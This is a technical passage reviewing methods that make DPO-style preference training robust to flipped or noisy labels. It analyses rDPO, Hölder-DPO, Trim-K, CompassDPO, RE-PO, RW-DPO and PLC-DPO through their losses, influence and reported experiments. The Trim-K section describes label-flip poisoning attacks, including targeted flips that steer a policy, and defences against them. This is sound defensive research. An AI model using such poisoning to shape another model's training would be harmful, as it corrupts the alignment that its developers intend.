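The running example shows the same thing. Its 130 wins and 70 losses are what one would expect if annotators had flipped one in six results at random. At ε = 1/6, the extra pull in rDPO is 0.25 per game, which adds 0.25 × (130 − 70) = 15 wins to the item's total. This restores the correct total of 145 and gives a score of −0.01. Conservative DPO's loss gives −0.83, which is further from the true score of 0 than the maximum-likelihood score of −0.51. However, the rDPO correction depends only on total wins and losses, so it would also add 15 wins to a record with the same totals but no flipped results.

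The correction is sensitive to the assumed flip rate. If the true rate is e but the analyst assumes ε, a pair with true preference p gets a fitted probability of

½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2e)/(1 − 2ε).

If the labels are clean but the assumed flip rate is 10%, a 90–10 preference becomes a certainty and its margin goes to infinity. The loss also has no lower bound, because the term −εm/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling as m grows. A network that can fit every recorded label can therefore keep reducing the loss by becoming more confident in all of them, including the wrong ones, whereas conservative DPO stops at q = 1 − ε.

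Chowdhury and colleagues rule out this problem in their theory by bounding the parameters. They show that the estimation error is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) for d parameters, n comparisons and a flip rate of ε, if the log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation, and the comparisons cover every direction of those features. By this bound, rDPO needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons at a 10% flip rate as DPO needs on clean data, and 25 times as many at 40%.

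There is another way to use a known flip rate. The recorded choice has probability ε + (1 − 2ε)q, so one can minimise −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)q]. Chowdhury and colleagues derive conservative DPO as an upper bound on this loss, but reject both losses because their averages over flips differ from the clean log loss. For this flip-aware likelihood the objection doesn't matter, since with the correct ε its expected value is still lowest at the true preference. Its pull is

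(1 − 2ε)q(1 − q) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)q],

which falls to zero as q does. It is therefore both consistent under random flips and redescending. In the running example, it gives a score within 0.01 of zero.

### IPO and a test with 40% flips

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, minimises (m − ½)², up to a constant factor, where m is the margin. Its pull, 1 − 2m, grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative, so a single label that the model confidently contradicts can have arbitrarily large influence.

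Random flips shrink every IPO margin by the same factor, so the order of the answers is unchanged. For a pair with true preference p, the best margin is p − ½ on clean data and (1 − 2ε)(p − ½) with flips at rate ε. This also holds when pairs share parameters, as long as the margins are linear in those parameters. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest applying their correction to IPO too, where it only raises the target margin from ½ to ½/(1 − 2ε).

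They tested these losses on film reviews from the IMDb dataset. GPT-2-large completed each review from its first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and trained on 10,000 of them with 40% of the labels flipped. The next table compares the rewards after 1,000 training steps with the margin that minimises each method's expected loss when 60% of the labels favour the better answer. SLiC, another method in the test, uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m).

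| Method | Best margin in theory | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 1 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | infinite | 0.99 |

DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. The rewards follow the margins almost exactly, which suggests the methods differed mainly in how far they let the model move from its reference. In this test, the clean label always favours the better review, so moving further is always right. A smaller β would also let plain DPO move further, so a fair comparison should tune β for each method.

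The losses ranked differently when the researchers trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. The mean reward was 0.78 with the plain log loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the corrected loss.

The true flip rate is unknown for Anthropic HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Chowdhury and colleagues tried rDPO with four values of ε, found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and used the same value for conservative DPO. With Llama-2-7B, the win rate improved on the initial model's by 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. With GPT-2-large, the improvements were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. Tuning ε only for rDPO gave it an advantage. We would also expect these results if a larger margin simply helps on this dataset, whether or not a tenth of its labels are wrong.

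### Best cases and worst cases

Several methods use distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for a range of possible data distributions instead of only the recorded one. Some of these methods treat suspicious labels in the opposite way to others.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces Dr. DPO, whose loss for the whole dataset is

−β′ log[average of q^(1/β′)].

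The parameter β′ is separate from β. If q is the model's probability for the observed label, a comparison's pull is (1 − q) × q^(1/β′), divided by the average of q^(1/β′) over the data. Labels that are improbable under the model therefore count for less. Despite the method's name, this amounts to training on a favourable reweighting of the data, because the loss equals the lowest value, over all reweightings, of the weighted log loss plus β′ times the divergence from equal weights.

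Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the average of q^(1/β′). This is the density power loss with α = 1/β′ but without its correction for overconfidence. When β′ is above 1, every fitted gap is therefore β′/(β′ − 1) times the true gap, even on clean data. At β′ = 1, the best fit is the same as for the sigmoid loss.

The paper also studies low-quality answers separately from wrong labels. In one IMDb experiment, the researchers added text from an untuned GPT-2-large to the reference model's training data but left the comparisons unchanged. The resulting DPO model had a lower reward than the one trained without the added text until its divergence from its reference reached about 10, after which the two performed alike. This measures the effect of a poor starting model, which changing the influence of individual labels would not address.

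Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, want models that still work when the prompts change. In each batch, their reward-model algorithm finds the weights that make the loss largest, within a limit ρ on their total variation distance from equal weights. This moves a share ρ of the weight from the best-fitting comparisons to the worst-fitting one. With 64 comparisons and ρ = 0.1, the worst-fitting comparison gets about seven times its normal weight. The extra weight can help if that comparison represents an unfamiliar kind of prompt, but it amplifies the error if the label is wrong. Mandal and colleagues report better average accuracy on datasets the model had not trained on.

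DPO-PRO, by Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, allows for uncertainty only in the preference itself. It starts from an estimated probability u that the first answer is better, which might come from several annotators' votes or a reward model. It then uses the least favourable probability p that satisfies

(p − u)² ≤ ρu(1 − u).

The worst case always shifts against the model's current preference, so if the model favours the first answer, the solution is p = max(0, u − √(ρu(1 − u))). The extra loss is (u − p) times the size of the margin, so the method adds almost no computation.

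For an estimate u above one half, the fitted probability is the larger of u − √(ρu(1 − u)) and one half. At ρ = 0.1, an estimate of 90% becomes 81%, and an estimate of 60% becomes 50%, so the method gives close pairs even odds.

With a binary label, u is 0 or 1, the allowance disappears, and DPO-PRO reduces to plain DPO. Most preference datasets have binary labels, so DPO-PRO does not protect against flipped labels in them. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with ε and 1 − ε if more robustness is needed, which gives conservative DPO plus a penalty on large margins.

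Their benchmark uses soft preferences on UltraFeedback, with a reward model's predictions as the truth. They simulate noise by mixing each true probability with its reverse, and report that DPO-PRO is more robust than DPO and earlier distributionally robust methods. Since this noise already moves every preference towards 50%, and DPO-PRO moves them further in the same direction, the method can't be recovering the true preferences. Any benefit must come from making the model more cautious.

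### Bounded influence and redescending influence

The following table compares the pull of the methods that work with binary labels at different fitted probabilities, rescaled to 0.5 at q = 50%. The last column gives the fitted probability for a true 90–10 preference with 10% flips. The flip rate ε is 0.1 for methods that need one, and β′ is 1.

| Method | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 90% | Fit to a 90–10 preference |
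|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 82% |
| Conservative DPO | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 76% |
| rDPO | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 90% |
| IPO | 5.10 | 2.70 | −1.70 | 58% |
| Flip-aware likelihood | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 90% |
| Dr. DPO | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 100% |

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, analysed most of these losses with influence functions. They considered a flipped pair, where the rejected answer is the better one, and let that answer's implicit reward go to infinity. The pair's gradient weight then approaches 1 for DPO, 1 − ε for conservative DPO and (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO, and grows without limit for IPO. They conclude that DPO, conservative DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO have bounded influence, that IPO doesn't, and that none of the five redescends.

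The last conclusion seems to be wrong for Dr. DPO. The theorem divides a flipped comparison's q^(1/β′) by the average over flipped comparisons alone, so both shrink together and their ratio need not vanish. But the gradient in the same proof divides by the average over the whole dataset, which stays positive when a few flips become very improbable. Their contribution to the gradient therefore falls to zero, so Dr. DPO does redescend.

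The bounded-influence results also assume that the gradient of each answer's log-probability has a fixed maximum length, which rules out the leverage points that can give one comparison unlimited influence under DPO. The analysis does not cover ROPO, a 2024 method by Liang and colleagues that Fujisawa and colleagues describe as enhanced by filtering.

### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues propose a redescending loss of their own, Hölder-DPO, based on a family of divergences that Kanamori and Fujisawa introduced in 2014. Let A be the average of q^γ over the data, and let B be the sum of q^(1+γ) over all possible data points. The part of the divergence that depends on the model is

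φ(A/B)·B,

where φ is a function with φ(1) = −1 and φ(h) ≥ −h^(1+γ). Choosing φ(h) = −h^(1+γ) gives a score equivalent to the gamma-divergence. Choosing φ(h) = γ − (1 + γ)h gives the density power divergence:

−(1 + γ)A + γB.

Hölder-DPO uses the second choice because it also allows an estimate of the contamination rate.

According to the main theorem, the influence of a flipped comparison is proportional to the DPO gradient times q^γ, apart from terms that don't depend on that comparison. This product goes to zero as the flipped label becomes less probable. However, the proof removes the other terms with a lemma that two parts of the gradient are each zero at the best fit, when only their sum has to be zero. For the exact density power objective, some influence can therefore remain even when the flipped label is very improbable, as in Kobayashi's theorem on measurements.

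The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues actually use doesn't have this problem. They regard B as intractable, because it runs over all possible prompts and answers, and replace it with the average of q^(1+γ) over the recorded comparisons. Each comparison then has the loss

−(1 + γ)q^γ + γq^(1+γ),

and, dropping a constant factor, the pull

q^γ(1 − q)².

The average gradient is zero at the best fit, and a flipped comparison's contribution to it vanishes as q goes to zero. The loss therefore redescends if the best fit is finite and the usual regularity conditions hold. At the default γ = 2, a label with q = 10% contributes 13% as much to the gradient as one with q = 50%, and a label with q = 1% contributes 0.2% as much.

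### What the implemented loss estimates

More seriously, the replacement leaves out (1 − q)^(1+γ), the density power term for the result that did not occur, so the implemented loss is generally not Fisher-consistent.

Suppose annotators prefer a to b with probability p, and the model gives this preference probability s. The pulls balance when

p·s^γ(1 − s)² = (1 − p)(1 − s)^γ·s².

For γ below 2, this gives

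s/(1 − s) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(2−γ)).

Every fitted gap is thus 1/(2 − γ) times the true gap. The fitted gaps are too narrow below γ = 1, correct at γ = 1, where the loss is squared error, and twice the true size at γ = 1.5. As γ goes to 0, the exact divergence approaches the DPO loss, but this loss does not, and its fitted gaps shrink to half the true gaps.

At γ = 2, the pull is q²(1 − q)², which is the same for a label and its reverse. The loss is therefore symmetric and, like the sigmoid loss, pushes s to 1 whenever p is above one half. With a separate margin for each pair, there is no finite best fit at which to define the influence function.

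Above γ = 2, the result can also depend on where training starts. At γ = 4, training on a 60–40 preference moves s towards 100% if s starts above 45%, but towards 0%, the wrong direction, if it starts below. DPO training starts at 50%, but updates from other pairs can move s below the threshold.

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that their aligned model approximates the distribution of the clean data. At the default setting, this can hold only if the clean labels are nearly certain. Their theory assumes something close to this because, like the argument for the gamma-divergence, it requires flipped labels to have almost no probability under the true model. Under that assumption, pushing preference probabilities to 0 or 1 does little harm. When reasonable annotators disagree, however, the model learns the majority's choice but not the size of the majority.

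The missing term is easy to restore because it can be computed from q, given the prompt and the two answers. Restoring it gives the ordinary density power loss for comparisons, which at γ = 2 has the same best fit as squared error. Fujisawa and colleagues call their approximation coarse and suggest that importance sampling might improve it, but the preference probabilities require no sampling.

### Estimating the share of wrong labels

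To estimate the contamination rate ε, Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's probabilities by a scale factor ξ. If the flips don't influence the fit, the remaining data look like 1 − ε times the clean distribution, so the best ξ should be about 1 − ε. For the density power divergence, the best ξ is A/B. The gamma-divergence doesn't change with ξ, so it can't be used to estimate ε this way.

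Replacing B with a sample average causes trouble here too. Since q^(1+γ) is never larger than q^γ, the estimated ξ is always at least 1. The researchers therefore multiply it by the average q, which gives

ε̂ = 1 − (average of q)(average of q^γ)/(average of q^(1+γ)).

This quantity always lies between 0 and 1. The paper also takes the minimum of it and 0, which would make every estimate 0, so "minimum" must be an error for "maximum". If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, ε̂ equals the share of flipped labels. The method then sorts the comparisons by q and flags as suspect the fraction ε̂ with the lowest values.

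The formula equals the covariance of q and q^γ divided by the average of q^(1+γ), so it measures how much the fitted probabilities vary between comparisons, whatever the cause. Suppose every pair has a true preference of 80–20 and nobody makes a recording error. A model that fits these preferences exactly gives ε̂ = 0.14 at γ = 2. A model that the default loss has pushed to certainty gives 0.20, because the formula then counts every minority choice as a wrong label. An untrained model, with q = 50% everywhere, gives 0 however many labels are wrong.

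### Experiments with Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the IMDb test from Chowdhury and colleagues with flip rates from 10% to 40%, training for three epochs and using ten random seeds. With γ = 2, Hölder-DPO had a higher average reward than DPO, conservative DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% and too low above that.

They also varied γ with 40% of the labels flipped. The last column of the table is the share of all flips that the method found, calculated from the two columns before it.

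| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were flips | Flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 0.25 | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.24 | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.31 | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 0.41 | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.44 | 79% | 86% |

The researchers say that a larger γ improves the estimate of the flip rate but makes flagging less precise. Part of that improvement is automatic, because ε̂ rises with γ for any fixed set of fitted probabilities. At γ = 8, ε̂ is already too high. The close match at γ = 6 is therefore weak evidence that the method can measure an unknown flip rate.

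The only consistent setting, γ = 1, did worst on reward and on finding flipped labels. This makes sense for the IMDb data, where a classifier assigned the original labels without any randomness. With 40% of the labels flipped, a consistent loss fits a 60–40 preference and keeps the model closer to its reference, while the default loss moves the model towards certainty, which is correct for these data. The experiment shows that the default works well on such data, but it doesn't test whether the model can recover preferences that were uncertain before any labels were flipped.

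The next test used Golden HH, a version of Anthropic HH in which GPT-4's answers replace low-quality ones. The researchers flipped up to 40% of its 42,500 training labels and trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. GPT-4 compared their answers with the preferred answers in the test data. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both models, and with Phi-2 it was the only method to exceed 50%. It also found the flipped labels almost perfectly. But these flips may be unusually easy to recognise, because GPT-4 wrote many of the preferred answers and a model can learn to identify its style.

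For larger models, they used OASST1, a set of multilingual conversations, and again flipped 40% of the labels. The win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were as follows.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The two redescending losses ranked first and second with both models. Hölder-DPO beat plain DPO by about five points. rDPO did slightly worse than plain DPO, although it had a large lead in Chowdhury and colleagues' IMDb test.

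Finally, Fujisawa and colleagues applied the method with Phi-2 to the original Anthropic HH labels and estimated that about 25% were wrong. Earlier studies had reported more than 25% inconsistent feedback in this dataset. But the estimator would give a similar figure for error-free labels if annotators typically split about 75–25. The researchers read some of the flagged examples and found that in many of them, both answers supplied information for a harmful request that a model should refuse. Neither answer in such a pair is good, so the label may reflect a hard choice more than a mistake.

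Removing the flagged comparisons raised the GPT-4 win rate of every method tested. Plain DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data even outperformed Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. So the flags are useful for training, whether they mark wrong labels or uninformative pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority's opinion as the truth and minority opinions as noise, and they advise against using it where minority opinions matter.

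## Removing or down-weighting pairs in preference training

A robust loss applies the same formula to the fitted probability of every label. Several recent methods instead give each pair its own weight, which can remove the pair from training, reduce its influence or reverse its label. Most of them treat a label as suspect when the model assigns it a low probability. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K Robust-DPO, which bases the weight only on the two answers, not on the label.

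### Trimming by gradient size

Yang and colleagues study log-linear policies, which give each answer a probability proportional to exp(ψᵀθ), where ψ is a fixed feature vector for the prompt and answer. The margin is linear in θ. Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's. As in logistic regression, flipping a label with fitted probability q changes the pair's gradient from −β(1 − q)v to βqv. This shift is βv for any θ.

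The defender can therefore work out before training how much damage each flip could do. The impact score of a pair is β‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A flip only reverses the sign of v, so an attacker who flips labels can't change the scores. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. The defender needs to know an upper limit K on the number of flips, but not which pairs were flipped. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair ranked r among the top K a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). This is almost the same as Trim-K when τ is small and almost the same as plain DPO when τ is large.

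Trim-K is therefore a filter for leverage. It would be no use in the plain Bradley–Terry model, where the scores would all tie.

Let N be the number of pairs, s₍ⱼ₎ the j-th highest score and δ the highest score among the pairs that remain. For any set of at most K flips, the gradient under Trim-K differs from that of DPO on the full clean data by at most

[Kδ + Σ_{j≤K} s₍ⱼ₎]/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term bounds the bias from trimming, since removing pairs changes the average gradient even if every label is correct. The second bounds the effect of flipped labels among the remaining pairs. If training stays within a bounded region, dividing the sum of the two terms by the curvature of the loss bounds the error in θ.

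This formula doesn't show that trimming helps, because with no defence, K flips change the gradient by at most Σ_{j≤K} s₍ⱼ₎/N, which is smaller. Yang and colleagues also give a tighter version that uses the actual trimming bias, which may be small because clean gradients partly cancel. They say that their stability theorem doesn't rank robust methods.

The experiments used a linear model on 384-dimensional sentence embeddings, trained on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured each learned policy's divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean labels. When the flips were in the highest-impact pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the ideal case for Trim-K, because K equalled the number of flipped pairs and the flips were in the pairs it removes. With the setting used for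 Soft-Trim-K, the flipped pairs kept 38% of their weight on average and still made up 14% of the total weight.

Another attack flipped selected labels to steer the policy towards a particular target. For this attack, the researchers added a penalty on the distance from the reference parameters. With the penalty, the divergence was 0.130 for DPO, 0.123 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.118 for Trim-K. In tests on three datasets, both trimming methods with the penalty had a lower divergence than DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were flipped, but at lower rates the bias they introduced could outweigh the effect of the attack.

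The guarantee doesn't extend to language models. Flipping a preference label in any model changes the loss gradient by the gradient of the margin, which is constant only if the margin is linear in the parameters. Beyond log-linear policies, Yang and colleagues report only preliminary tests with small nonlinear policies.

### Adjusting the worst pairs in each batch

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts pairs during training. Its earlier name, Winsorized DPO (wDPO), comes from the statistical practice of replacing extreme values with less extreme ones.

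After the first 30% of training, the method looks in each batch for pairs whose loss would fall most if their labels were reversed. This fall is

−log q + log(1 − q) = −m,

so the search simply finds the most negative margins. Each chosen pair gets a weight w on its reversed label, and the average w in a batch can't exceed a set budget. The pair's pull becomes 1 − q − w, as in conservative DPO with a separate flip rate for that pair.

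The method also reduces the highest losses in the batch. If a loss L exceeds a threshold t, set at a chosen quantile of the batch, the method replaces it with

(1 − λ)L + λt.

The strength λ depends on how far L exceeds t and on how many margins in the batch are negative or weak. If t stays fixed during the update, the pair's influence is multiplied by 1 − λ, so the pair drops out at λ = 1. Winsorising the loss is therefore a gradual form of trimming, whereas Huber's cap leaves an extreme pair with influence equal to the cap.

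The analyst must choose the budget and the quantile, but doesn't need to know the flip rate. Liu and colleagues trained four models on about 26,900 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. With the original labels, GPT-4.1 mini gave the following win rates (%).

| Model | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.2 | 46.5 | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 85.5 |
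| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 82.7 | 88.9 | 90.2 |

CompassDPO is far ahead of plain DPO but leads Dr. DPO by at most 2.5 points. The rates of unsafe answers in the same table are consistent with about 800 test prompts, which would make each lead over Dr. DPO about one standard error. Liu and colleagues report that their method's advantage is clearest when they deliberately flip labels.

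### Estimating the reliability of labels

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PO*, start from the fact that annotators differ in expertise and effort. Suppose annotator k records the correct preference with probability η. If the model gives the recorded label probability q, the chance of seeing that label is

ηq + (1 − η)(1 − q).

This is the flip-aware likelihood from the previous section, with ε = 1 − η. An earlier version of the paper, *RE-PO* (2025), sets out the algorithm, which alternates two steps:

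1. Compute the probability that each label is correct, w = ηq / [ηq + (1 − η)(1 − q)].
2. Train the model with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on its reverse, and update each annotator's η from the same w's.

RE-PO estimates the flip rate instead of requiring it in advance, and can estimate a separate rate for each annotator. The same model appeared in 2013 as Crowd-BT, a method for crowdsourced rankings.

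In the running example, with one η for all the games, the records of 50 and 80 wins fit exactly at a score of 0 and a reliability of 83%. If the flips are in the even games instead, the estimated reliability is 100%, and the score returns to the maximum-likelihood value of −0.51. The method also fails to find any mistakes when a neural network can memorise every label, because the likelihood is then highest when q and η are both 1.

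*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the same likelihood but gives each comparison its own reliability weight w. A weight of 1 gives plain DPO, ½ makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. The data alone can't determine so many free weights, so the method, RW-DPO, adds a penalty for lowering a weight below 1. As the weight falls, the penalty rises at first and then levels off, so it stays finite even for complete reversal.

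Before updating the weights, RW-DPO divides all the margins by a robust measure of their spread. Let z be the result for one comparison and q = σ(z). On the first pass, a comparison with z below zero gets the weight

w = min{1, (1 − e^(−c))(1 − q)/(1 − 2q)},

where the analyst chooses the cut c. A label keeps full weight unless z is below −c. Repeated passes can lower the weight further, and a separate setting determines whether it can reach 0. With the settings for language models, c = 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005, even the most improbable label keeps a weight of about 0.54. Such a label retains less than a tenth of its DPO pull, so in practice RW-DPO trims gradually and never reverses a label.

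Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels. Suppose the true margins m are known and each label is equally likely to be flipped or correct. The best possible test then misclassifies a label with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 10% for a 90–10 pair. Identifying every flip among 20,000 comparisons requires every |m| to exceed about log 20,000, or 9.9.

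Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO recovers the direction of the parameters in a linear model even when a fixed share of labels is flipped. The proof requires an initial fit that already points in nearly the right direction. It also requires true margins that grow faster than log n, so that uncorrupted labels almost always favor the response with the higher true score. They state that their language-model settings fall outside the theorem.

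### Clean, flipped or tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add the possibility that neither answer is clearly better. Their method subtracts a running mean from each margin and divides by a running standard deviation. From the result z it computes three scores:

- clean: log π_clean + z/τ_dir
- flipped: log π_flip − z/τ_dir
- tied: log π_tie − |z|/τ_tie

The π's are starting weights for the three states, and the τ's control how quickly the scores respond to z. A softmax of the scores gives the weights of three losses: the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and log(1 + e^|m|), which discourages a large margin in either direction. PLC-DPO begins as plain DPO and gradually introduces this mixture, which has more effect on pairs where one state clearly dominates.

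Cho and colleagues caution that these weights aren't calibrated probabilities. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.265 when they had flipped 5% of the labels and 0.470 when they had flipped 30%. The weight rises with added flips but is much larger than the fraction flipped. One reason may be that subtracting the mean makes every below-average margin count as evidence of a flip, even if the model agrees with the label.

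Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for rDPO, the runner-up. The next table shows the results of a noise test, which compared answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on flipped UltraFeedback labels with those from DPO trained on the original labels.

| Labels flipped | rDPO | Dr. DPO | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
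| 5% | 49.4 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 55.6 | 66.9 |
| 10% | 46.9 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 55.0 | 65.6 |
| 20% | 35.0 | 43.1 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 71.3 |
| 30% | 26.9 | 33.8 | 38.8 | 56.9 | 61.9 |

These figures come from single training runs and 80 questions, so each has a standard error of five or six points. In Cho and colleagues' rerun, RE-PO averaged 49.2% across the 57 combinations, showing no advantage over DPO. But RE-PO estimates a separate reliability for each labeler, and this test flips labels at random regardless of who supplied them, so it creates no differences in reliability for RE-PO to detect.

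### An outside test of PLC-DPO

Luo and colleagues reran PLC-DPO with its published code and settings. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with three random seeds. They then used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to compare the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
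|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

This is the closest any result in this section comes to independent replication, although a competing method's developers ran the test, using the same benchmark and the same kind of judge. It confirms that PLC-DPO's win rate holds up as flips increase, but PLC-DPO's lead over clean-label DPO is only about four points, much less than on the 80 questions. There seems to be no outside test of Trim-K, CompassDPO or RW-DPO yet.

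Finding the flipped labels can't explain most of these gains. Luo and colleagues measured how much weight PLC-DPO placed on reversed labels, and the share of that weight on flipped pairs equaled the flip rate, as it would by chance. RW-DPO was more selective, but it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. In the test with 30% of labels flipped, removing every flagged pair would still have left about a quarter of the remaining labels wrong. Plain DPO had already fallen to 41.7% with a fifth of its labels flipped.

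Both methods also beat DPO on data without added label flips. Luo and colleagues note that down-weighting makes the margins larger, so part of the gain may come from letting the model move further from its reference, as with rDPO.

Their simulations are more informative because the true parameters are known. When 10% to 40% of the labels were flipped at random, the average relative error of the coefficients was 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for trimmed logistic regression, 0.39 for PLC-DPO and 0.38 for RW-DPO. Most of this improvement was in the size of the coefficients. The average error in their direction, which determines the ranking, was 0.38 radians for all four methods.

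When the flips were only in pairs with true margins of at least 3.5, classical trimming did nearly as well as RW-DPO. Trimming found 94% of the flips, and 95% of the pairs it removed were flipped. For RW-DPO, these figures were 95% and 91%. PLC-DPO found 99% of the flips, but only 35% of the pairs it flagged were flipped. The researchers tuned every method on clean validation data, which may have avoided the usual difficulty of choosing how much to trim.

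### Learning the weights

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to set the weights. Suppose annotators prefer a to b with probability p, but after flips the recorded share is p̃. If labels for a get weight g₁ and labels for b get weight g₂, the best margin is

log[p̃/(1 − p̃)] + log(g₁/g₂).

The weights correct for the flipped labels exactly when g₁/g₂ equals the true odds divided by the recorded odds. For a 90–10 preference recorded as 82–18, labels that pick the favourite need about twice the weight of the others.

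Learning this ratio as the theorem describes requires clean labels. To avoid needing them, Qu and colleagues translate each prompt into Chinese and back, then choose weights that make the trained model's preferences agree across the two versions. The model can still make the same error on both, so agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. Qu and colleagues report gains over several DPO variants on summarisation and Anthropic's dialogue data, mainly at medium and high flip rates.

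Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, weight individual tokens because a rejected answer may still contain correct steps. Their ideal weight falls exponentially with the product of the flip probability and the size of the token's gradient. It therefore accounts for both leverage, as Trim-K does, and wrong labels, as the other methods do. Both quantities are hard to obtain, so PORT instead uses the rank of each token's probability within the batch.

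### Ranking pairs and choosing how many

Most of these methods rank pairs in nearly the same order, although their formulas differ. The log loss, CompassDPO's gain from reversing a label, RW-DPO's weight and PLC-DPO's odds of "flipped" against "clean" all depend only on the margin, as does RE-PO's probability for labels from the same annotator. With the same fitted model, these methods would therefore target the same pairs first as classical trimming, but differ in how many they adjust and by how much.

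Reversing a label often has nearly the same effect as deleting it. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 5%, the reversed label has a probability of 95% and a pull of only 0.05. But PLC-DPO and RW-DPO assess labels by rescaled margins. At β = 0.01, the value Luo and colleagues used for both methods, a difference of 20 in the log-probability ratios gives a margin of 0.2, so a reversed label has almost as much pull as the original.

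The methods also fail differently when they adjust the wrong number of pairs. Classical trimming that removes too many pairs discards genuine upsets, which widens the gaps between scores. If K is too small, Trim-K's guarantee no longer holds. If K is too large, Trim-K loses precision, but because it chooses which pairs to remove without using their labels, fitting the remaining clean pairs still leads to the true parameters if the model is correct. The bound counts this loss of precision as bias because it measures how far the estimate is from the one fitted to all the clean data.

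CompassDPO's quantile marks some losses in every batch as extreme, even when no labels are wrong. RW-DPO has no fixed quota, but its total correction also changes little with the flip rate. It was 3% with no added flips and 5% with 30% added flips, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate.

### Surprising but sincere labels

As with Hölder-DPO, a label to which the model assigns low probability may reflect a minority view or a hard case. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that DPO already tends to favour the majority because it assumes everyone shares the same preferences. Down-weighting low-probability labels strengthens this tendency.

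Estimating annotator reliabilities can worsen the bias against minority preferences. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer one style of answer and 20% always prefer the other. RE-PO's likelihood is highest when the first group has a reliability of 1, the second has a reliability of 0, and the model assigns probability 1 to the majority's style being better. The method would then reverse every minority label and count it as support for the majority's style.

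The developers' replies mostly concern hard cases. Liu and colleagues say that many high-loss pairs are useful, so they reduce these pairs' influence instead of removing them. Luo and colleagues likewise prefer down-weighting flagged pairs to reversing their labels when the flags are unreliable, and they leave ties and partly reliable labels to future work. Trim-K does not assess whether labels are correct, but it discards the pairs whose answers differ most in their features, regardless of who labelled them.

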